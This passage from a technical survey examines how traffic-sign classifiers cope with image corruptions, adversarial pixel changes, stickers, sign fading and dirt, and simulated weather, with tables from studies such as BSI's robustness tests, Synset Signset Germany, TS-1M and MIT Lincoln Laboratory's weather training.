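The copy of GTSRB on Hugging Face includes the clean images and seven corrupted versions of the full test set, each with 12,630 real photographs altered by one type of corruption: contrast, Gaussian noise, impulse noise, JPEG compression, motion blur, pixelation or spatter. The supplied training set has no corrupted images, so unless users add corruptions during training, all seven types are new to the classifier at test time.

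All the corruptions except spatter belong to ImageNet-C's main 15, but the four weather corruptions in that group, including snow and fog, are missing. None imitates a faded sign, and spatter is the closest to dirt. Each corruption comes in only one version, with no stated severity level. Users can therefore rank classifiers on these sets, but can't calculate a standard mCE or find the severity at which a classifier begins to fail.

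The same seven corruptions appear in research on model merging, which combines the weights of several networks, each trained for a different task, into one. In *AdaMerging*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the corruptions with Hendrycks and Dietterich's methods and merged four versions of CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and their captions. One version had been tuned on GTSRB, one on car models and two on aerial or satellite images. In *Merging Multi-Task Models via Weight-Ensembling Mixture of Experts*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with a method that chooses the mix of weights separately for each image. The table shows accuracy on GTSRB in per cent.

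| Test set | Fixed merge | AdaMerging | Merge chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.1 | 96.3 | 99.1 |
| Contrast | 70.6 | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| Motion blur | 64.2 | 94.1 | 97.8 |
| Pixelation | 66.6 | 90.6 | 97.0 |
| JPEG compression | 60.0 | 90.1 | 96.2 |
| Spatter | 54.3 | 89.4 | 96.0 |
| Impulse noise | 40.4 | 77.5 | 91.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 76.0 | 78.2 |

The two kinds of noise did the most damage under all three methods. Pixelation did little damage on signs, but in the same experiment it reduced the per-image method's accuracy on car models from 78.8% to 0.4%. Losses on other photographs may therefore be a poor guide to losses on signs.

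But these figures are not a fair estimate of what an ordinary sign classifier would lose. AdaMerging and the per-image method both adjust to unlabelled test images, including the corrupted ones, to make their answers more confident. A classifier in a car has to name a sign without first adapting to a large set of images with the same damage. The fixed merge does not adjust to the test images, but its clean accuracy of 75.1% is far below that of a normal GTSRB classifier. The CLIP version tuned only on GTSRB, with a clean accuracy of 98.7%, would be the natural baseline, but neither group reported its accuracy on the corrupted sets.

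GTSRB's own photographs can also be used to test robustness to lighting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that split the ten largest classes into dark and bright images, then trained classifiers on the dark ones and tested them on the bright ones. Ordinary training methods reached about 50% accuracy. Training that also used a generative model to turn dark signs into bright ones did 10 to 20% better. The work calls the dark images night-time pictures, but Stallkamp's group filmed only by day, so the images more likely show signs in shade or against the light. The results suggest that a GTSRB classifier's usual accuracy depends on training with both dark and bright images.

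### A search for each image's weak point

Berghoff and colleagues are from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Zurich company LatticeFlow. According to BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area*, the underlying 2020 case study was the office's first investigation of how far the reliability of AI systems can be tested under different environmental conditions.

The group trained two networks on GTSRB. The network they call pre-trained is Inception-v3, a standard image network that was trained on ImageNet before they tuned it on signs. It takes 299×299-pixel images and has a clean accuracy of 99.0%. The self-trained network is a smaller version trained only on GTSRB. It takes 32×32-pixel images and has a clean accuracy of 97.4%. Training for both included random crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees, small changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue,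 and some greyscale images.

For each type of change, the group tried many transformations of every test image within set limits. The result is a robustness score:

robustness score = correctly classified images that stay correct under every transformation tried ÷ all correctly classified images

Images that the network misreads when clean don't count, so a less accurate network isn't penalised again for those errors.

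| Change | Self-trained (%) | Pre-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Rotation | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 95.5 | 98.8 |
| Brightness, uniform | 93.9 | 96.6 |
| Scaling | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| A limited number of pixels (L₀) | 61.3 | 96.8 |
| Brightness, uneven | 37.4 | 56.1 |
| One sticker | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| All pixels by a small amount (L∞) | 53.5 | 2.1 |

These scores count a sign as correct only if the classifier reads it correctly under every transformation the group tried, so they depend on how many it tried. Suppose a classifier misreads a sign under 1% of all noise patterns. Its average accuracy on that sign is 99%, but the chance that it reads the sign correctly under all of ten random patterns is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and for a hundred patterns the chance is 37%. A robustness score of 98.8% under noise is therefore a stronger result than an average accuracy of 98.8%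 on the same noise. Like accuracy under attack, it is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

Some of the high scores probably reflect the training, which included random changes to rotation, brightness and hue. Berghoff and colleagues note that robustness depends at least partly on what the training images contain. Gaussian noise wasn't one of these changes, yet both networks scored above 95% on it. Without a network trained on unaltered images for comparison, we can't tell how much the random changes contributed to any of these scores.

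The group also looked for patterns among the failures. The self-trained network misclassified some images of the priority-road sign, a yellow diamond that GTSRB's winning committee also sometimes got wrong. These included images with direct sunlight, very low light, an object in front of the sign, or a background that resembled it.

### Uneven light and stickers

The scores depended heavily on whether brightness changed evenly across the image. Making the whole image lighter or darker left the scores at 93.9% and 96.6%. When the group let some parts become lighter while others became darker, as happens when a shadow falls across a sign or its surface reflects the sun, the scores fell to 37.4% and 56.1%.

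There are two likely reasons. A uniform change in brightness keeps the order of light and dark areas, while an uneven one can make a white field on one side of the sign darker than a red rim on the other. Uneven light also gives the search many more options. Uniform brightness has only one setting, so a search can cover its range closely and will find few unexpected failures. Uneven light has a separate setting for each part of the image, so even a classifier that handles most shadows correctly may fail on one pattern. The self-trained network's 37.4% means that the search found at least one harmful lighting pattern for 63% of the images, not that the network misreads 63% of signs in dappled shade.

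The sticker scores also come from a worst-case search. The group placed one ordinary sticker on the sign and varied its position, size and angle. It found a placement that caused an error for about two thirds of the images with the self-trained network and nearly three quarters with the pre-trained one. The stickers carried no pattern designed to fool a network, so the errors came from which part of the sign they covered. A passer-by doesn't search for the worst spot, so the average sticker should cause fewer errors than these scores suggest. But a sticker stays in place for months, and if it covers the wrong part of a digit, every car with the same classifier may misread that sign.

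The network with higher clean accuracy did better under both kinds of brightness change but worse on stickers. A city with many stickered signs therefore could not rely on clean accuracy to choose between the two.

### Two changes at once

Real images are rarely just shifted or just enlarged, so Berghoff and colleagues also tested pairs of changes. In their main example, 94.7% of images were robust to every shift tested and 93.0% to every change of scale, but only 85.5% were robust to the two combined.

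Some drop is inevitable. The combined test includes shifts without scaling and scaling without shifts, as long as both ranges include "no change". An image that fails either single test must then fail the combined one too. The shift test excludes 5.3% of images and the scaling test 7.0%. How many they exclude between them depends on the overlap:

| Overlap between the two groups of failures | Images surviving both single tests |
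|---|---|
| Every shift failure is also a scaling failure | 93.0% |
| The failures are independent | 0.947 × 0.930 = 88.1% |
| No image fails both tests | 100 − 5.3 − 7.0 = 87.7% |

The measured 85.5% is below even the lowest of these figures, so the classifier must have labelled at least 2.2% of the images correctly under every shift and every change of scale separately, but incorrectly under some combination of the two. That share would be 2.6% if the failures under shifts alone and scale changes alone were independent, and 7.5% if they overlapped completely.

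A plausible cause is that enlarging and shifting the sign both use up the margin around it. If a sign fills the middle 80% of the crop, enlarging it by a fifth makes it span 2% to 98% of the width, and shifting the original by 10% of the width moves its edge exactly to the border. Either change alone keeps the whole sign in the picture, but together they make it span 12% to 108%, cutting off a strip.

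Rotation and blur, by contrast, showed no sign of causing additional failures when combined. Of the images, 96.1% survived rotation, 96.9% survived blur and 93.5% survived both, close to the 93.1% expected if the failures were independent. Rotation and blur alter a sign in unrelated ways, and testing them separately would have predicted the combined result quite well.

Berghoff and colleagues don't identify the network behind these examples. The 93.0% for scaling matches neither network's score in the single tests (89.0% and 96.9%), which suggests that they used different limits for the pairs. But they found lower scores for most pairs, and a drive through rain at dusk combines more than two changes. A classifier that passes many single-corruption tests may still fail when corruptions combine, even if each is within its tested range.

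### High scores on natural changes and almost none on L∞

The pre-trained network kept 98.8% of its correct answers under Gaussian noise and 99.5% under rotation, but only 2.1% (roughly 260 of 12,500 images) under L∞ changes. The self-trained network, which had lower clean accuracy, kept 53.5% under L∞ changes.

A much simpler classifier helps to explain how the noise and L∞ scores can differ so widely. Suppose the score for the correct sign is a weighted sum of N pixel values, and all the weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. If every pixel value moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about

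ε × w × √N.

An attacker who knows the weights can choose the harmful direction for every pixel value. Nothing cancels then, and the score falls by

ε × w × N.

The chosen change is √N times as strong as the random one, although both alter each pixel value by the same amount. The ratio is about 55 for a 32×32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and about 518 for a 299×299 image, which has 268,203. These ratios show why passing a noise test gives so little assurance against an attack of the same size per pixel. They are not exact for Inception-v3, because real networks are not weighted sums and their weights vary in size.

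They may also help to explain why the network with larger images did so much worse. Berghoff and colleagues attribute part of the difference between their networks to structure and input resolution, even though they accounted for resolution in designing the tests. The order reversed under L₀ changes, with the pre-trained network scoring 96.8% and the self-trained one 61.3%.

The score could probably fall below 2.1%. Berghoff and colleagues mainly tested naturally occurring changes and covered targeted attacks only to a limited extent. They expect specialised attacks to lower the scores further, and think this weakness will be much harder to repair than some of the natural ones. They give the exact limits of each test in a separate technical report, and the 2.1% can't be compared with accuracies at 8/255 from other studies unless the limits match.

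These results show that a network can be robust to several natural changes while having almost no robustness to L∞ changes. They don't show whether training on natural changes raises or lowers the L∞ score, because both networks trained with the same random crops, rotations and colour changes, and they differed in architecture, input size and pre-training. Testing whether robustness transfers would require two networks that differ only in that training.

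## Fading, dirt and wear on the sign face

Apart from stickers, nearly every change in the tests so far affects the whole image. Ageing affects only the sign, and it changes each colour and each part of the surface differently. Road engineers have measured this ageing for decades, but few researchers have tested classifiers on aged signs under controlled conditions.

### How a sign ages

Most road signs are metal panels covered with retroreflective sheeting, a film of tiny glass beads or prisms that sends headlight beams back towards the car. According to the Manual of Traffic Signs, a specialist website, the coloured inks are translucent, so a red rim also looks red at night, while black ink is opaque and stays dark. Sunlight can therefore damage both the sign's pigment and the film's ability to return light. The US Federal Highway Administration attributes much of the lost reflection to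 ultraviolet light, moisture and pollutants. It also warns that inspectors can't easily judge a sign's night-time visibility by day.

Colour and reflection can fade in either order. According to the Manual of Traffic Signs, ultraviolet light makes the pigmented layer of simple beaded sheeting more opaque, so a sign can look good by day but be hard to read at night. *An Analysis of the Factors Influencing the Retroreflectivity Performance* (2022) suggests the opposite order for young signs. In its Danish samples, which were up to five years old, the relationship between colour and reflection was the reverse of that in Swedish road signs up to 36 years old. This may be because the colour deteriorates first, which lets the sign reflect more light for a while.

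A faded stop sign can fail FHWA's standard because its red reflects too much light relative to its white. FHWA sets minimum reflection values of 35 for the white and 7 for the red, and the white must also reflect at least three times as much light as the red. Suppose the white measures 90 and the red 20, a ratio of 4.5. If bleaching raises the red to 40, both colours are still well above their minimums, but the ratio falls to 2.25 and the sign fails.

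In other measurements, red lost its retroreflectivity fastest. Khrapova (2023), in *Research of Influences on Retroreflectivity of Traffic Signs*, left sheeting samples from three manufacturers on a roof in Prague for 46 months, tilted at 45 degrees to speed up ageing. Red samples from one manufacturer lost 68.6% or 79.5% of their retroreflectivity, depending on the grade, while the most durable white samples lost about 2%. But the tilt exaggerates the gap between colours, because it made red age 3.00 times as fast as on signs in service and white only 2.25 times as fast.

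How much a sign ages also depends on its location. Sørensen and Lundkvist, in *Durability test of retro-reflecting materials for road signs* (2005), compared samples from nine Nordic sites after six years. At Røros in Norway, where traffic is light and snow covers the road in winter, the samples on a sign away from the road still looked new, while samples at some other sites had visibly aged. Signs beside the road generally aged more than nearby signs away from traffic, probably because passing vehicles throw up particles that scrape the surface.

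The evidence on whether sun-facing signs age faster is mixed. Sørensen and Lundkvist mounted signs facing north and south along the same roads and found no significant difference between them. *An Analysis of the Factors Influencing the Retroreflectivity Performance* reports faster fading on signs that face south or west. However, its model treats the compass bearing as a number from 0 to 360, so signs at 1° and 359° are at opposite ends of the scale although both face north. The paired signs are the better evidence, though Khrapova found some differences by orientation in Prague, Beijing and Shanghai.

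Dirt also reduces reflection, but rain can reverse the loss. Khrapova measured 82 in-service signs when dirty, after moderate rain, after heavy rain and after washing. Average reflection differed by 8% to 64%, depending on the sheeting. The effect of dirt was not statistically significant in the group with the 64% difference, so much of that difference may be due to scatter in the measurements. In one beaded grade, 71% of the signs were below the legal minimum for new sheeting until heavy rain washed them.

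*Sign Retroreflectivity*, a maintenance guide from the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT), lists fading as a sheeting defect alongside cracking, peeling and shrinkage, which rain can't repair. Where sheeting peels off, the ink and the reflective layer come off with it. The bare patch looks grey by day and nearly black in headlights, so its outline can be faint at noon and strong at night. Corrosion adds brown stains and rough edges, which a classifier may mistake for part of the pictogram.

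There is some evidence that these losses affect cameras in cars. Khrapova tested a car's sign-recognition system on 100 signs and found an average recognition distance of 41.7 metres. Among signs that stood alone on their posts, the distance depended on both the reflection and the contrast between the sign's colours, and was shortest where both were low. The system missed four signs completely. Three of them were below the minimum reflection level, and Khrapova left them out of the statistics, which therefore probably understate the effect.

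### Why one filter can't imitate age

A filter that changes the whole image can't reproduce colours that age at different rates. Suppose a new speed-limit sign has a white field with a brightness of 230 out of 255, a red rim at 70 and black digits at 20. The sun bleaches the rim to 170 but doesn't change the digits. The difference between rim and field falls from 160 to 60, while the digits still differ from the field by 210.

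A contrast filter strong enough to make the rim this pale would multiply every difference by 60 ÷ 160, or 0.375, which would also reduce the digits' contrast from 210 to 79. A classifier that relies on the digits might therefore recognize the real sign easily but fail on the filtered one. A milder filter would keep the digits sharp but leave the rim too dark, as CURE-TSR's decolorization does.

Real damage also has texture. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025), which uses learned damage as an attack, compares photographs of damaged signs with signs given generated wear and signs with only their colours changed. It measures how far apart the image sets are in the features that a neural network extracts. The distance was 25.46 for generated wear and 37.01 for colour changes alone. On a second set of real damaged signs, the distances were 71.64 and 89.34. The generated wear was closer both times,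 but its distance nearly tripled on the second set, so wear learned from one collection of signs may not represent another very well.

A daytime filter also does not reproduce how reflective sheeting looks in bright light. Maletzky and colleagues report that bright areas of the sheeting seem to spread over the edges of adjacent dark areas, so thin strokes in a pictogram can disappear even though the ink is intact. They suggest adding this effect to future tests because none of their ten corruptions imitates it.

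### How Synset Signset Germany makes a worn sign

*Synset Signset Germany* comes much closer to real ageing than a filter does, because it damages the sign before placing it in a scene. Anne Sielemann and colleagues at two Fraunhofer institutes and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology first presented the dataset in 2024. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. **Fade each colour.** The program starts from a clean drawing of the sign and separates it into black, white, red, orange, yellow, green and blue. It fades each colour by a random amount, based on measurements of real signs. The fading is even across all areas of the same colour.
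2. **Add dirt.** A random-noise program lays a grey mask over the drawing. Some of the shapes are irregular, and others are rectangles that stand for the remains of old stickers.
3. **Make the surface look worn.** A generative network turns this simple template into a realistic texture with stains and scratches. The team trained it on more than 200 worn signs, with help from the city of Karlsruhe's civil engineering department.
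4. **Render the scene.** The program puts the textured sign on a pole and lights it with one of 327 recorded surroundings, turned to a random angle. In three quarters of the images it also places a tree nearby to cast shadows, though the shadow doesn't always reach the sign.
5. **Imitate the camera.** The last step adds errors in exposure and white balance, lens blur, lens flare, noise, motion blur and sharpening.

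The result is 105,500 images, 500 for each of 211 sign types. The first 43 types match those in GTSRB. The team rendered every image twice, once with Cycles, which traces the paths of light through the scene, and once with OGRE, a faster and simpler program.

The generative network works on 32-centimetre square patches of a sign, so it doesn't need the sign's type. It can produce worn versions of rare or new signs without photographs of them, but it also loses any link between a sign's type and its usual damage, such as the particular dirt that might collect on wildlife warning signs along country roads.

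The real signs also contained too little yellow, green and purple, so the team randomly swapped the red, green and blue channels of the training patches. As a result, the network learned much the same scratches and stains for every colour. If red ages faster than blue in these images, the first step must cause the difference.

### What the drop from 99.9% measures

The team trained a ConvNeXt-Small network on each of four image sets and tested every network on all four. CATERED is an older synthetic set made with a driving simulator. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

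| Trained on | GTSRB | Synset (Cycles) | Synset (OGRE) | CATERED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9 | 89.4 | 87.4 | 77.1 |
| Synset (Cycles) | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Synset (OGRE) | 98.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 84.6 |
| CATERED | 76.4 | 50.0 | 48.6 | 86.1 |

The network trained on GTSRB made about one mistake in a thousand on GTSRB's own test images and more than one in ten on the synthetic signs. This gap doesn't measure the effect of fading and dirt alone, because the synthetic images differ in many other ways. They include night scenes and steep viewing angles, and their pictograms follow German designs from 2017 onwards, while GTSRB's photographs date from 2010. Maletzky and colleagues showed with Austrian and German signs how much a redrawn pictogram can lower accuracy.

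The GTSRB network scored 2.0 points lower on the OGRE version than on the Cycles version, although both show the same signs with the same wear. That difference must come from the way the programs calculate light, which is one of these other causes. To isolate wear, the team would need a third version with undamaged textures and everything else unchanged. If the GTSRB network scored 95% on that version in Cycles, for example, wear would account for 5.6 points of the drop and the other changes for 4.9.

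Networks trained on synthetic signs came within 1.7 points of the network trained on GTSRB when tested on real photographs. This is strong evidence that the synthetic images are useful for training, but weaker evidence that their wear is realistic, because GTSRB only includes the wear its signs had in 2010. Training on a wide range of somewhat unrealistic damage might work just as well.

The team suspects that the generated textures helped its images beat CATERED by such a wide margin. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in lighting, scenery and camera effects. Training on Synset images made without the third step would test the explanation directly.

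### The fading test that is still missing

Sielemann's team used the pipeline for a controlled robustness experiment, but they varied only motion blur. They tested a GTSRB-trained ResNet-18 network on synthetic signs with no blur, medium blur and strong blur, and its robustness scores were 0.90, 0.88 and 0.84. These scores come from a series of statistical tests that certify a level of correct answers at a chosen confidence, so they are not plain accuracies.

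The team also measured which pixels influenced the network's answers. Without blur, 74% of the positive influence came from pixels on the sign. This fell to 63% with medium blur and 58% with strong blur. Blur made the network rely more on the background, a change that accuracy alone would not reveal. The same measurement would be useful for faded signs, because a network may also rely more on the background when the sign's colours are weak.

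No published study seems to have run the equivalent test for fading and dirt, although the pipeline would allow it. A researcher could generate 20 scenes for each of the 43 GTSRB sign types, 860 in all, and keep the light, camera and pole the same within each scene. Combining five levels of fading with five levels of dirt would give 25 versions of every scene, or 21,500 images, about a fifth of the size of the existing dataset.

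Each level of dirt should keep the stains from the level below and add more. Otherwise a heavier level might hide no more of the sign than a lighter one, as with CURE-TSR's dirty lens. The position of the dirt matters as well as its area, since a stain across a digit can make the sign harder to recognise than a stain of the same size on the border. For fading, one series could bleach all the colours together and another only the red.

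Each scene would appear in all 25 versions, so the researcher could see at which level the classifier's answer changes and whether fading makes dirt more harmful. Berghoff and colleagues found that shifting and enlarging a sign together caused more failures than the separate results for each predicted. Fading and dirt could combine in the same way, because a grey stain stands out less from a pale rim than from a dark one and may blur the sign's outline.

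Even this test would leave out some real damage. *Synset Signset Germany* reports that its method doesn't distinguish between types of dirt and wear, includes no grey sign areas, and doesn't simulate retroreflection. Its night scenes therefore can't show a sign that looks fine by day but returns little light from headlights. Sielemann and colleagues also warn that synthetic images must meet a much higher standard for testing than for training, because a test has to predict errors on real roads.

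Researchers could check the prediction by photographing old signs just before a city replaces them, then photographing the new ones from the same spot in similar light. The difference in accuracy between the old and new signs would reflect every kind of real wear. If the pipeline produced a similar difference with matching levels of fading and dirt, researchers could have more confidence in its results for other signs.

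### A graded list of simulated damage

A second approach is to draw the damage directly on photographs. Zhang, Owor and colleagues (2025) did this in *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment*, a paper submitted to a January 2026 transport conference. They wanted to tell road authorities which signs to replace, so they trained three vision-language models, networks that take in both pictures and text, to describe a sign's condition in a few words.

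They had 647 photographs of undamaged signs and 89 of damaged ones from Columbia, Missouri, and added 317 damaged signs from a public dataset. To balance the two groups, they created another 300 by applying simulated damage to signs in good condition. Most of these got a single effect, 20 got two and 10 got three. The effects come from a list with three levels of severity, and these examples show its range:

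| Aspect | Slight | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Light blur, lower contrast | Motion blur, partly hidden text | Cracked text, graffiti |
| Colour | Mild loss of colour, warm tint | Strong loss of colour, shifted hue | Inverted colours, missing colour channel |
| Surface and shape | Worn edges, small dents | Warped shape, stickers | Broken corners, collapsed shape |
| Surroundings | Light shadow, glare | Branches at the edge, raindrops | Dense foliage, poles in front |

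The list covers more kinds of damage than Synset does, including bent panels and broken corners. But unlike those in ImageNet-C, its severity levels don't represent increasing amounts of the same damage. Colours lose some saturation at the slight level but may be inverted at the severe level. A classifier could handle severe saturation loss and still fail at the severe level because of inversion, so the list can't show how accuracy changes as a sign fades.

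Some of the effects are also hard to match to real ageing. Bleaching can turn a red rim pink but not cyan, as inverting the colours would. The list attributes inversion to severe chemical or surface damage, and the missing colour channel to sensor failure or extreme ageing. Other effects, such as motion blur, come from the camera and would disappear in the next photograph.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well the simulated damage matches real damage overall. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how closely its words matched those chosen by human annotators. LLaVA, one of the two best models, averaged 0.70 for legibility, 0.68 for colour and 0.67 for surface and shape. These averages combine real damaged signs, simulated ones and undamaged ones. Separate scores for each source would show whether the models describe simulated damage better than real damage. Training a model without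 the 300 simulated signs would show whether those signs improved the descriptions of real damage.

The study also illustrates how a sign's appearance can differ between day and night. The framework used a laser scanner to estimate retroreflection and marked 68 of 462 signs for immediate replacement, all because they returned too little light. The model had described one of these, a stop sign, as faded but clear and easy to read. The exact count is doubtful because the formula gave impossible negative values for some signs. Even so, the scanner could be used to check for a problem that photographs alone would have missed.

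### Small signs in TS-1M

Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, tested a much wider range of models on naming signs. Their dataset, TS-1M, combines images from many countries into 454 sign types. It has 1,267,558 images, including artificially altered copies that enlarged the collection by about 30%. One of its special test sets, called "low-clarity", contains crops smaller than 30×30 pixels, whatever the condition of the sign, so it doesn't isolate the effects of fading or dirt.

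The table compares percentage accuracy on these small crops with accuracy on the full test set. All the models had further training on TS-1M.

| Model | Full test set | Small crops | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.33 | 93.13 | 2.20 |
| BLIP | 94.48 | 91.75 | 2.73 |
| ConvNeXt | 94.28 | 90.88 | 3.40 |
| LLaVA | 94.06 | 89.26 | 4.80 |
| ResNet50 | 92.60 | 87.68 | 4.92 |
| BLIP2 | 94.32 | 89.31 | 5.01 |
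| Vision Transformer | 92.44 | 86.22 | 6.22 |
| MAE | 91.60 | 83.32 | 8.28 |

CLIP, BLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA are vision-language models. Zhao and colleagues credit the best results to knowledge from text, which may make up for missing visual detail. But learning from text is not enough by itself, since BLIP2 and LLaVA lost about as much accuracy as ResNet50, which learned only from labelled images. How each model was adapted to signs may also matter, since the image-processing parts of BLIP2 and LLaVA stayed fixed during training on TS-1M.

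The early training of the image-processing part seems to make a large difference. CLIP, the Vision Transformer and MAE use the same basic design for this part, but CLIP was first trained to match images with captions, the Vision Transformer to classify labelled photographs, and MAE to fill in hidden parts of images. Their losses on small crops range from 2.20 to 8.28 points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because CLIP also classifies signs by comparing the image with the names of sign types, while the other two use an ordinary classifier.

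CLIP also needed the training on signs. In a separate test without it, CLIP classified only 6.6% of signs correctly when given the list of sign types, and LLaVA classified 10.6% correctly. A general vision-language model is therefore not suitable for difficult signs without further training.

These results are a poor guide to performance on worn signs. A small crop loses fine strokes but can keep strong colours, while a faded sign seen up close can have sharp strokes and almost no colour. Shrinking an image can also hide small scratches and specks of dirt by averaging them with surrounding pixels. TS-1M probably contains many worn signs, given how many collections it draws on, but the benchmark can't measure how well CLIP or any other model classifies them until someone labels the signs' condition.

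## Training on simulated snow, rain and camera faults

Classifiers usually do better on damage that resembles something in their training images, so several groups have added simulated weather or camera faults to the training set. In January 2026, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared eight training methods on CURE-TSR's snow and rain. Their best methods use a neural network trained to turn clean sign images into snowy or rainy ones.

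### A network that makes weather

The idea comes from *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, by Alexander Robey, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas. Snowfall has no simple formula, as rotation does, so they had a program learn from examples how snow changes a picture. Their variation model, G(x, z), takes a clean picture x and a short list of numbers z, and returns a picture of the same sign in different conditions. Changing z might turn a dusting of snow into a blizzard.

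Robey's group built G with MUNIT, an existing network that translates between two kinds of picture. It needs one pile of clean signs and one of snowy signs. Nobody has to label them or find the same sign in both conditions. Training combines four tasks:

1. An encoder splits each picture into a content code, which should record the sign, and a style code, which should record the weather.
2. A decoder rebuilds the picture from its two codes, and training penalises any difference from the original.
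3. The decoder for snowy pictures also combines the content of a clean sign with a random style code. A second network tries to tell the result from the snowy pictures in the pile, which pushes the decoder towards convincing snow.
4. An encoder reads the generated picture, and training penalises any change in the two codes. This discourages G from turning one sign into another.

The random style code is z. G then stays fixed while the classifier trains.

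The classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how well G simulates the weather. In a test on photographs of house numbers, Robey's group saved eight versions of a G that changes contrast, after between 10 and 4,000 training steps, and trained a classifier with each. The earliest version produced only random noise, and its classifier did about as well as one trained without G. Later versions gave higher accuracy, so the gain came from what the extra pictures showed and not just from having more of them.

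### Random weather, the worst of ten, and a gradient search

During training, the classifier sees each clean picture together with an altered copy. Ideally, the copy would show the hardest weather that G can make for that picture, which means solving

maximise L(G(x, z), y) over all z in the allowed range,

where L is the classifier's loss and y is the correct label. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues approximated this in three ways. *Random variation* draws one z and uses whatever comes out. *Worst of k* draws several, ten in this study, and keeps the one with the highest loss. *Gradient search* runs ten steps of PGD on z instead of on the pixels. The team also tried two hybrids, which start the gradient search from a random z or from the worst of ten.

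Pixel PGD is the special case where G adds z to the picture and the range keeps every value of z below ε. The two searches still cover very different sets of pictures. On a 32×32 colour image, PGD can change each of the 3,072 values separately, but only slightly. The weather search varies far fewer numbers (Robey's group used two to eight, depending on the images). Changing them can turn a dark pixel white where a snowflake lands, but the search is limited to pictures that G can generate.

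Small changes to the eight numbers that control the simulated weather can alter a snowy picture in at most eight independent directions, while an attacker who edits pixels has 3,072. A classifier could resist changes in all eight and still be vulnerable in many of the others. Gradient search therefore falls between corruption training and adversarial training, because its pictures show weather but are chosen to make the current model fail.

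### Accuracy in heavy snow and rain

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues trained on 19,610 clean CURE-TSR images of 14 sign types, scaled to 32×32 pixels. The dataset has only 10,626 undamaged real crops, so thousands of the training images must come from its simulator. Their small classifier had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They tested it on 3,334 images per severity level and averaged each result over five runs from different random starts.

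The baselines were ordinary training on clean images, pixel adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and AugMix, which randomly mixes several simple image operations. The team trained the weather methods once at severity 2 and once at severity 5. The table shows percentage accuracy at severity 5 where the paper states it.

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | below 70 | 57.9 |
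| Pixel adversarial training | below 70 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | about 55 | 29.7 |
| Random variation, severity 5 | 76.1 | 59.2 |
| Worst of ten, severity 5 | 76.2 | 59.5 |
| Gradient search, severity 5 | 75.8 | 62.8 |
| Random variation, severity 2 | – | 66.1 |
| Gradient search, severity 2 | – | 70.2 |

In snow, the three weather methods scored within half a point of one another and more than five points above every baseline. Training on snow produced the gain, and searching for the hardest snow added nothing measurable. The methods barely differed in mild snow. At severity 2, for example, one hybrid scored 97.2% and pixel adversarial training scored 96.6%.

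Worst of ten may have matched random variation because it barely selected for harder weather. In the procedure that Robey's group published, the program draws new weather for a whole batch of pictures at once and keeps the draw with the highest total loss. In a batch of 64, easy and hard pictures largely cancel out. If the losses follow a bell curve, keeping the worst of ten draws raises the average loss by only about 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 if the program chose separately for each picture. The Lincoln Laboratory team may have changed this step, but the near-identical scores suggest that it did not.

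Training on severity-5 rain with random variation gained only 1.3 points over clean training, while training on much milder rain gained 8.2. Gradient search gave the same order, with 70.2% after mild rain and 62.8% after heavy rain. Snow gave the opposite order, and severity-5 training helped two of the methods by 2 to 3 points. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the corruption. They don't explain why, but G may simulate heavy rain poorly. If its streaks hide or distort the sign, the classifier is training on images that no longer show what their labels say. Asking people to read a sample of G's rainy signs would test this.

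### Confidence, cost and chance

If a classifier's confidence is low in heavy rain, another system can make the decision, so the team also measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. At severity 5, ECE was about 20% to 22% for the three weather methods trained at that level, and above 30% for clean training and pixel adversarial training. AugMix's ECE reached 54.6% in rain.

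The improvement in ECE looks less impressive next to the accuracies. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. In rain, that would be 62.8 + 20.6 = 83.4% for gradient search trained at severity 5, and 29.7 + 54.6 = 84.3% for AugMix. The two networks would be about equally confident, although the first is right twice as often. Its lower ECE would therefore come from more correct answers, not from lower confidence in wrong ones.

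All eight methods produce classifiers of the same size, so the classifiers need the same amount of computation to run in a car. Gradient search took longest to train, followed by worst of ten, random variation, pixel adversarial training and clean training. One random variation took longer than ten steps of pixel PGD, probably because G is a large network and this classifier is tiny. With a bigger classifier, the order of those two could reverse.

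Random variation needs about a tenth as many search steps as gradient search, and the team argues that it performs almost as well. They compared the best version of each method at severity 5 using Welch's t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The gaps were not significant for accuracy in snow (p = 0.650), calibration in snow (p = 0.591) or calibration in rain (p = 0.343). The only significant gap was for accuracy in rain, where gradient search was 4.1 points better (p = 0.016).

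With five runs per method, a non-significant result doesn't necessarily rule out a large difference. The 95% interval for the snow accuracy gap is narrow enough to do so (−1.3 to 1.9 points), but the interval for rain calibration is not (−2.2 to 5.4). The one significant result is also fragile, because a common correction for running four tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The paper has no such test of weather training against clean training. The gap between those two in snow is large enough that this hardly matters, but a lead of 1.3 points in rain could easily be chance.

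### Had the variation model already seen the test weather?

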